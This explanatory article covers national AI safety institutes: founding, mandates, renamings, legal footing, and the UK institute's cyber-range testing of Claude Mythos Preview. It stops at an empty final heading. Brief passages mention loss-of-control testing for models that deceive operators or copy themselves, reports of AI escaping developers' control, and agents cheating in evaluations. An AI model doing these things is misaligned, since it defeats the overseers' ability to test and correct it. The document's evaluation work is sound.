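# National AI safety institutes: their mandates, their funding and what the public is told

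## What a national AI safety institute is and where the first ones came from

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems, researches the risks they pose and advises the state. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in late 2023. Nine countries now have one, and the European Union and China each have a body that does some of the same work. Most institutes have no power to compel companies, so they can test a model only if its developer lets them or has already released it. The British and American bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, but people in the field still call all such institutes AISIs.

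A regulator, such as a medicines agency, can impose duties on companies and penalise breaches. British ministers ruled out that role at the start, writing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the new body "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would also not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. A company could therefore launch a product despite an alarming test result, and the institute could only tell people about the result.

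A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publishes agreed specifications for others to apply, but does not normally test one company's product before launch. The distinction is less clear in the US, where the centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and both writes voluntary guidelines and runs tests. A university laboratory may run similar experiments, but it chooses its own questions and does not report to a minister. A company's own safety team can examine a model most closely, because it has access while colleagues are still training it, but it works for the company that wants to sell the model.

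A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualifies one year is usually well behind the leading models the next. The host body is the ministry, agency or research organisation that an institute is part of. It typically employs the institute's staff and holds its budget, and the institute's director reports to the host body's leaders.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers first choose a question, such as whether a model can give real help to someone attacking a computer network. They then choose or build a set of tasks, run the model on them under recorded settings, score the results and read the transcripts for signs that the test itself went wrong. Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until the model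 performs as well as it can. Careless elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says, though, that testers should decide beforehand whether to measure what a model can do at its best or what it will do in ordinary use, and set up the test to match.

Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Testing before release matters most for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. In the United States, developers frequently provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure what the model can do on requests that the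 public version might refuse.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

The British founding paper gives several reasons for not relying on developers' own test results, even though developers know their models best and were already testing them in 2023. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Companies followed no common standard of quality or consistency. Ministers also wanted assessments free of commercial pressure, and they thought they could not write sensible rules for a technology that their own officials did not understand.

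A separate argument was about national security. Testing whether a model would help somebody build a weapon requires knowing how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret. The UK government concluded that only governments could run such tests. This is probably the most durable of the reasons, because it would still apply if every company tested its models carefully and published everything. It also shaped the American agreements that NIST announced in May 2026, which allow for testing in classified settings.

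A public tester has no product to sell, which is a major advantage, but it is less independent if it relies on companies for access to their models. The companies then decide which models it sees and how early, and an institute that embarrasses a developer may worry about losing access to future models. The founding paper presented evaluations as an early warning system and acknowledged that they might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that its safeguards worked.

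The main argument about these institutes ever since has been whether it is enough for them to give warnings they cannot act on. The question had become pressing in Britain by October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

### From a British taskforce to eleven bodies

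The British institute began as a smaller team, the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government created in April 2023 as a start-up inside the civil service. Its purpose was to build the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*.

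Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, and it launched a week later, on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The science secretary wrote to a House of Lords committee on launch day and confirmed the date of the announcement (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the launch as putting the Taskforce on a permanent footing.

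The institute also had a narrower remit than the Taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that it took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the ministry kept responsibility for finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's AI industry. Britain therefore launched its institute with a working team already in place, which few later founders could do. By its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release.

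The US announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November, between Sunak's speech and the British launch. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and his administration placed the new institute within NIST. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* covered the move at the time. Britain can fairly claim the world's first institute, but only by a few days, and the claim depends on counting the Taskforce. The American institute had no director until February 2024.

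At Bletchley the leaders of ten countries and the European Union also met ten AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments present: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Japan opened its institute in February 2024. In May 2024, at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted jointly, the same eleven signed a statement of intent to work together on the science of AI safety and to link their institutes in a network, though some did not yet have one. Euronews' *World leaders agree to launch network of AI safety institutes* (2024) reported that only the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in setting up an institute by then.

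Canada and South Korea opened their AI safety institutes in November 2024, India and France announced theirs in January 2025, and Australia followed in November 2025. The table gives the month in which each government launched its institute or designated an existing body for the role. Where marked, it gives the month of the announcement instead.

| Country or bloc | Current name | Founding date | Host body |
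|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 (announced) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| European Union | European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
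| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announced) | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry |
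| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 (announced) | None of its own: a network of public bodies under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None: an association of existing organisations |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

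Britain broke up its science ministry in July 2026. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* and the government's web page for the institute. The institute's separate website still described it as a directorate of the old ministry, so references that rely on that site give the wrong host.

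The American centre has had three names. It was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the present name by 12 October, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) used it on 24 November. The centre is still formally part of NIST, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that staff were answering to the White House.

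The European AI Office and the Chinese association fit the type least well, for opposite reasons. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has more power than an institute because it enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models as well as doing testing. It represents the EU among the institutes because no other EU body does comparable work.

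China's association is less closely tied to the state than an institute usually is. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and state-linked research organisations and represents them jointly to foreign counterparts. Several of these members already evaluated models under their own names. The association has no central laboratory like Britain's, and no single ministry is in charge. Anyone who wants to know what testing China does has to look at each member separately.

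### The international network

The network that governments agreed to form in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but are not listed as members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. India and China are not members.

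Some members had no safety institute, although the original name implied that they all did. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, described institutes from all ten members coming together. At the time, Australia was a year away from announcing one, France had yet to set up INESIA, South Korea's was due to open the following week and Kenya had none. A government could join without an institute by sending whichever officials dealt with AI safety.

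At that first meeting the members signed a mission statement on research, testing, guidance and wider participation. They and several charities also announced more than $11 million for research into the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. Members had jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had released for anyone to download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to add invented facts when told to work only from a given text. According to Jackson, they found that minor differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes could therefore examine the same model in good faith and publish different scores, a problem that much of the network's later work addresses.

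The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took its present name in December 2025. Members confirmed the name at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of that month, and Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the statement to Monday 8 December. Some pages about the network put the change in February 2026, probably because the first substantial documents under the new name appeared then, among them NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), released on 13 February.

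The official reason for the change was a renewed focus on the science of measurement. It also came after Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their own bodies earlier in 2025. The two governments describe the network's purpose quite differently. British ministers talk about public trust and the adoption of AI, while NIST wrote that American participation aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments with such different aims can still cooperate on how to run a test properly.

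According to the February documents, the members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They also agreed that evaluators should check how models perform across languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The members could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much to publish when the details of a test might help someone misuse a model.

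They took these questions up again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document there. It advises third-party evaluators, meaning testers who belong to neither the developer nor its customers, on choosing benchmarks, making tests comparable, elicitation and record-keeping. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how individual institutes took on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products, including their tools and settings, whereas most evaluations cover only the underlying model. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a result could change, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worth running. Canada's argued that evaluators should publish as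 much as possible about their aims and methods but withhold material such as chemical, biological or cyber test questions, which could help an attacker or leak into the next model's training data and spoil the test.

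## What the institutes are told to do

An institute's mandate is the set of tasks and limits that its government, or anyone else with the authority, sets for it. Governments have written mandates in different kinds of document. Britain's is a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament when the institute launched. The American centre has had three texts: a strategic vision of May 2024, a press statement of June 2025 and a list of six tasks on its web page in November 2026. All of these documents leave most day-to-day decisions to the people running the institute. The UK government wrote that its institute would adjust its activities within one overall mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

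### Five functions

The tasks in these texts fall into five groups: testing models, research, guidance and standards, advice to government, and international work.

The British paper put testing first and set four priorities for early evaluations. One was dual-use capabilities, which have both useful and harmful applications, such as help with cyber-crime, chemistry, biology or large-scale disinformation. Another was societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. The third was models' safeguards, which the institute would attack to see whether they held. The last was loss of control, where testers would check whether a model could deceive a human operator, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene. The paper allowed some of the work on societal impacts to happen after release, using data on how people used a system and reports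 of what had gone wrong.

Britain made research a separate function of its institute because ministers thought that testing might never be enough to assess every risk. They suggested building governance tools, such as ways to check training data for bias or verify that a company was following the rules. They also wanted research into better evaluations. The institute was supposed to do only research that universities and companies could not or would not do.

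The American institute had similar tasks at first. The Commerce Department created it to support the department's duties under President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Its goals included advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good practice. The law firm Akin Gump's summary of the strategic vision, *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024), lists the institute's tasks as testing advanced models, doing technical research and writing evaluation guidelines.

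The American texts put more emphasis on guidance and standards than the British one, as might be expected, since the American centre is part of a measurement agency. The British paper promised only to support more standardisation and better practice in evaluation. The American centre drafts guidelines itself and helps industry to write voluntary standards. In November 2026 NIST asked for public comments on the centre's draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extent to which a model improves what people can do. Comments are open until 22 February. Another project concerns AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. NIST wants industry to lead on standards for agents, while the centre helps with research into their security and how to establish their identity.

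Advising government can mean explaining a new model to ministers or giving more practical help. The British institute was to pass its findings to a unit in the science ministry that tracked AI risks, and to give other parts of government technical support. The American centre works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on ways to test models. According to NIST, it also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies are choosing AI products. Advice on purchases could have more effect than a general warning, because a government can decline to buy a product without passing a new law.

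The two countries differ most over international work. Britain's institute was to share results with other countries where companies would deploy the models. It also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. The American institute likewise set out in 2024 to help launch a scientific network. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

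The table compares the stated tasks. It treats the American lists of 2025 and 2026 as one because they are nearly identical.

| Function | UK institute, 2023 | US institute, 2024 | US centre, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes: misuse, societal impacts, safeguards and loss of control | Yes: potential and emerging risks of advanced models | Yes: demonstrable national security risks, plus the capabilities and vulnerabilities of foreign systems |
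| Research | Yes, as a core function | Yes, both its own and coordinated with others | In part: collaborative research with industry, but no separate research task |
| Guidance and standards | In part: supports standardisation and good practice in evaluation | Yes: guidelines for evaluation | Yes: security guidelines and help with voluntary standards |
| Advice to government | Yes: findings for policymakers and regulators, and technical support | Yes: supports the Commerce Department's duties under the 2023 order | Yes: joint work with defence, security and intelligence bodies |
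| International work | Yes: shares results and supports a scientific report | Yes: helps launch a network of institutes | Yes: opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome and promotes American standards |

An institute can do work that its task list leaves out, and it may give listed tasks very little attention. The centre's 2025 and 2026 lists have no separate line for research, but its web page has a research blog with a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. The British paper said only that the institute could support a process for the public to report harms from AI systems and a panel of experts from different parts of the world to help assess risks.

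### One evaluation from start to finish

As an example of the testing function, Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyber-attacks. The institute has tracked this capability since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally because it considered the model too powerful.

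Testers used two kinds of task. Capture-the-flag challenges are self-contained puzzles in which the solver must find hidden text by getting past the security of a deliberately weak system. They measure individual skills well, but a real attack requires combining many skills in the right order without losing track. The institute therefore also built what it calls a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone.

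This range imitates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps. A human professional would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. The institute gave the model ten attempts and recorded how many steps it completed in each. Counting steps distinguishes a model that stops at the second step from one that stops at the thirty-first, which a pass-or-fail score would not.

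Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the range in 3 of its 10 attempts. No model had previously completed the range, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had solved challenges at that level before April 2025.

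The attempts varied widely around that average. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older Opus 4.6 averaged overall, although Mythos Preview was much better at finishing.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise success rate. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 11% to 60%. The result is still good evidence that the model can sometimes complete the attack, which is probably what matters most for security, since an attacker can try again.

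The simulation was easier to attack than a well-protected company would be because it had no active defenders or security monitoring. The institute concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. Quinn, a technology journalist, emphasised that the researchers could not tell whether the model posed a real threat to well-defended systems. Both accounts are fair, but a headline that reported only one of these findings would mislead readers.

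The institute used the result mainly to inform other people about the risk and to update its estimate of how quickly AI is improving at cyber-attacks, not to approve or block the model, which Anthropic had already decided to restrict. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber-attack capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute could not yet say whether the trend had changed or whether this was a single jump.

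In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on the 32-step range could easily be luck. Completing the second range is stronger evidence of improvement. At least one model had now finished each of the institute's ranges, so the institute would need harder ones to keep measuring progress among the most capable models.

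### How wording sets the scope

The Mythos test would fit any of the British or American mandates, since all of them cover threats to national security. Whether a mandate covers other risks depends much more on its wording. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, says the 2024 American vision covered "national security, public safety, and individual rights". A test of whether a model discriminated against job applicants would have fitted easily under individual rights. The same test would be hard to justify under the 2025 statement, which tells the centre to evaluate capabilities that may pose risks to national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

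The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that can already be shown in a test or an incident. Loss of control is one of the four priorities in the British paper but is not on the American list. Many people would have called it speculative in 2025. By autumn 2026 ABC News had noted alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, so officials could reasonably argue that the risk was now demonstrable. The phrase "such as" leaves the list of three examples open, so the centre could take on loss of control without a new mandate, but a director who preferred to avoid the subject could point out that it is not listed.

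Mandates also limit which systems an institute may examine. British ministers acknowledged in their paper that "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" were contested terms, and used them to mean the cutting edge of the technology. The terms covered highly capable general-purpose models, as well as narrow systems (those that do one specific task) with a high potential for harm. A specialised tool for designing biological molecules might therefore qualify, but an ordinary product recommendation system would not. The paper included open-source systems as well as those that companies control.

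Under its 2025 mandate, the American centre assesses both American systems and those of adversaries, and it looks for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence" in the foreign ones. It used this part of the mandate in 2026 to evaluate two Chinese models whose weights anyone could download, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Sometimes an agency other than the safety institute decides which models a government scheme covers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 White House executive order, has the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order also provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to such models. Separately, the Commerce Department's centre can test models under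 its own task list.

The wording of an institute's mandate also determines what it may do with its findings. The British institute only informs decisions. The international report that its staff supported was meant to summarise existing research without recommending policies. Ministers still expected companies to respond to the institute's findings and to act where governments identified potential risks.

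The American centre recommends, through guidelines, how developers should test or secure their systems. A guideline might cover how to measure uplift, but not whether a company should release the model it has measured. The centre's task list contains no duty to advise on individual releases, though officials may give opinions in private. Headlines about a government "clearing" a model can therefore mislead, because neither institute's published mandate includes that task.

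### New names and old tasks

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work would not change, and these two statements are hard to reconcile.

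The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a database of AI policies, says the change broadened the mandate to include cyber threats, offensive capabilities and hostile uses of AI. This is misleading about the tasks, because the founding paper had already listed cyber-crime and weapons among the priorities in 2023 and stated that both safety and security were in scope. The team on criminal misuse was new. Otherwise the change mainly narrowed the mandate, since societal impacts, explicitly including bias, had been one of the four priorities. The OECD also dates the new name to January 2025, a month too early.

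The new name could also give the wrong idea about the kind of security the institute works on. In the founding paper, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attack, for example by stopping thieves from copying a model. The renamed institute mostly studies how people could use a model to harm others, which the paper classed as safety. One example is the Mythos evaluation, which the institute could have carried out under its original name and mandate.

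In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. Most of the practical work continued, and the centre would still test models, make voluntary agreements with developers and help to write guidance. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less the same. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the core mission.

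FedScoop was right about the methods, which stayed the same, but they now served narrower public concerns and more openly national aims. Public safety and individual rights no longer appeared among the risks to study. The centre's work now included comparing American and foreign systems, assessing the state of international competition in AI, and resisting foreign regulation. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw a move from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because it promised that national security standards would no longer limit innovators but also said the centre would make sure that systems met them.

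The next change, in 2026, was almost entirely a change of wording. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, with the last two letters standing for the new term. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than humans at almost everything. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order instead defines SI as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so even simple AI systems now count as SI.

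NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, in nearly the same words. "SI" replaces "AI", and the text refers to NIST staff where the earlier one named a particular NIST laboratory. The examples of demonstrable risks are identical. The centre changed in other ways in 2026, including in its leadership and in what it publishes, but none of these changes came from new tasks.

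The centre may be renamed again. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish it in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would give the abbreviation CAISI a second meaning. Comparing the old and new task lists for added, deleted or reworded duties is the simplest way to see whether a change of name also changes the work.

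### The dispute over narrower remits

Critics of the British change, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected mainly to the removal of bias from the institute's remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect society, and the founding paper had said the new institute would build on its work on societal impacts, among that of other bodies. The case against narrowing the remit is that these harms are already happening, while some of the severe risks remain uncertain. Ministers made much the same point in 2023, when they wrote that existing harms would probably increase as more of society used AI. A biased system can also affect many people through small decisions without causing an incident dramatic enough to count as a security threat.

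Defenders of the narrower remit reply that a small institute has to choose, and should do the work that nobody else can. Britain's AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers in early 2024, when it described its approach to evaluations, and a team of that size cannot study every way AI might hurt people. A university can examine a public chatbot for bias, but it cannot easily run weapons-related tests that depend on secret knowledge. The founding paper also told the institute to avoid research that others were already doing, so defenders see the narrower remit as quite close to the original plan.

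That argument is persuasive about weapons but weaker about social harms in general. Outside researchers can test a finished product, but they usually cannot see a model before release or obtain the company's records of how people use it. According to the British paper, evaluations of societal impacts were expected to draw on such usage data. A public institute with good relations with developers might be able to get it when a university could not. Removing the topic from the institute's remit could therefore leave some of this work undone, unless whoever takes it over has similar access.

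Security risks are also hard to separate from social ones. The British paper put persuasion under both headings, because a persuasive model could help a criminal deceive one victim or could affect an election. The two also overlap in the American mandate. It includes evaluations of malign influence through foreign systems, which could cover slanted political answers, but no matching task for American systems. The centre can thus study some social effects of AI if the model comes from an adversary. That makes sense as national security policy, but it would be an odd way to protect users, who could be misled by a model from any country.

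Some American defenders of the 2025 change gave reasons other than limited capacity. Lutnick presented it as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation, which is an objection to the old priorities. CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, supported the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and asked the administration and Congress to give NIST enough resources. A reader can support concentrating scarce testers on severe risks without agreeing with Lutnick that earlier work on other risks was censorship.

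NIST kept some work on bias. Its consortium of outside organisations, set up in 2024 alongside the institute, also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. But one of the consortium's six new task groups covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another covers risks and impacts, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium had about 280 members at the time, but NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings or achievements. The task group offers some reassurance that bias is still assigned to someone. It is a poor substitute for a named duty on the centre itself, because outsiders can hold the centre to a published task but have had little way of knowing what the consortium does.

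The defenders have the better case on what a small team should do first, and the Mythos test is a fair example of work few others could have done. But their case depends on another public body studying social harms, with enough access to do it properly. The British institute's 2023 mandate included that work. The 2025 announcement removed the focus on bias without giving any other body the institute's access to unreleased models.

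## What a mandate rests on in law

Peter Kyle could drop bias from the British institute's work with an announcement because no act of Parliament had put it there. If a statute had listed the institute's tasks, he would have had to ask Parliament to amend it. Governments have used five kinds of instrument to set up institutes, and the table ranks them by how hard each is to undo. For each kind, it shows who can end or rewrite the mandate, what the institute can compel companies to do and what it must report.

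| Instrument | Who can end or rewrite the mandate | What the institute can compel | What it must report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial announcement | The minister or a successor, at any time | Nothing | Only what its host body must report | The US centre since June 2025 |
| Policy paper | The government, by publishing another | Nothing | Only what ministers promise in the paper | United Kingdom |
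| Executive order or cabinet decision | The president or cabinet, or their successors | Only what an existing law already allows | Reports inside government, often unpublished | India |
| Budget line | The legislature, usually every year | Nothing | How it spent the money | Canada |
| Statute | The legislature, by amending or repealing it | Whatever the statute grants, which may be nothing | Whatever the statute requires | South Korea, European Union |

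Most institutes rest on more than one of these, since even a body with a statute needs a budget. The order of the table is also a poor guide to power. South Korea's statute, for example, creates a body that has no authority over any company.

### Instruments short of a statute

The American centre shows how quickly a mandate can change when it depends on an announcement. In late May 2025 the Trump administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. The following week Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name and a new list of tasks. Congress had no part in the change, which an internal NIST presentation (2025) describes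 simply as Lutnick's announcement, made under the president's direction.

Lutnick had already ruled out regulatory powers in a speech at an awards ceremony on 27 May. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying of AI, "We're not going to regulate it." A later secretary could announce the opposite policy, but would still need a law to make companies comply.

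A policy paper is only slightly harder to undo. The British government presented its 2023 paper to Parliament, but MPs did not vote on it, and ministers can replace it at any time. Its main advantage is that it gives reasons for the tasks it sets, so if ministers later drop a task, critics can ask why those reasons no longer apply.

An executive order binds officials, but it binds companies only where an existing law allows it. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 contains no such duty. Under its scheme, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing,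 preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the White House briefly considered a government review of models before release, then settled for a voluntary scheme.

A cabinet decision works in much the same way in a parliamentary system. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to develop AI in the country, in March 2024, and the government announced the safety institute as part of it ten months later. A future cabinet could end or redirect the programme without a vote in parliament, although parliament would still need to approve the money.

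A budget line at least involves the legislature. Canada's government put its institute in the federal budget of April 2024, seven months before the institute opened. When a legislature funds a body, it shows that it wants the body to exist, at least for that year, but it seldom defines the body's powers. Congress has repeatedly funded the American centre but has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out.

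### Britain's promised law

The British institute still has no statute of its own. Ministers can create, merge and move parts of their departments without legislation if Parliament approves the spending, and they moved the institute to the Cabinet Office this way in July 2026. The institute cannot demand a model, a document or an answer from a company. It also has no legal duty of its own to report to Parliament, although parliamentary committees can question ministers and officials about its work.

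The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, included a commitment to seek suitable legislation. But ministers did not list an AI bill alongside it. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. He said the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

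Neither change has happened. Ministers published no such bill in 2025, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. The move to the Cabinet Office brought the institute closer to the prime minister, roughly the opposite of what Kyle had described.

Because of the delay, the agreements are still voluntary and the institute's independence rests on custom. Ministers may well respect its judgement, but they could block publication of an awkward result without breaching any statutory duty.

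### How the American institute outlived its executive order

The US AI Safety Institute existed largely to carry out duties under Biden's executive order on AI. It stayed open even though Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It kept its name for more than four months after the revocation and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Commerce Department created the institute, not Biden's order. The order gave duties to the department and NIST, and the department set up the institute to help with them. Congress founded NIST, which has its own statutory authority to work on AI. When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost some of its tasks, but NIST could still employ the same people to test models. A second order three days later told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or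 rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. That gave Lutnick an opportunity to close the institute but did not require him to.

Legal authority explains why the institute could survive, but not why officials wanted it to. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. The group favours the institute and so has an interest in saying this, but there is other evidence for the claim. FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed* reports that in September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise the institute under a new name, and that a Senate committee had advanced its own version. A Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, sponsored the House bill. Neither bill became law, but the new administration could see that the institute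 had Republican support.

Developers' duty to report their test results to the government depended on Biden's order and ended when the order was revoked. The revocation therefore did more to limit what the government could demand than to weaken the body that might have used the information.

The centre's position still depends on what officials decide. In October 2026, according to Reuters, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which did not require amending any law. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

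### The bill to put the American centre into law

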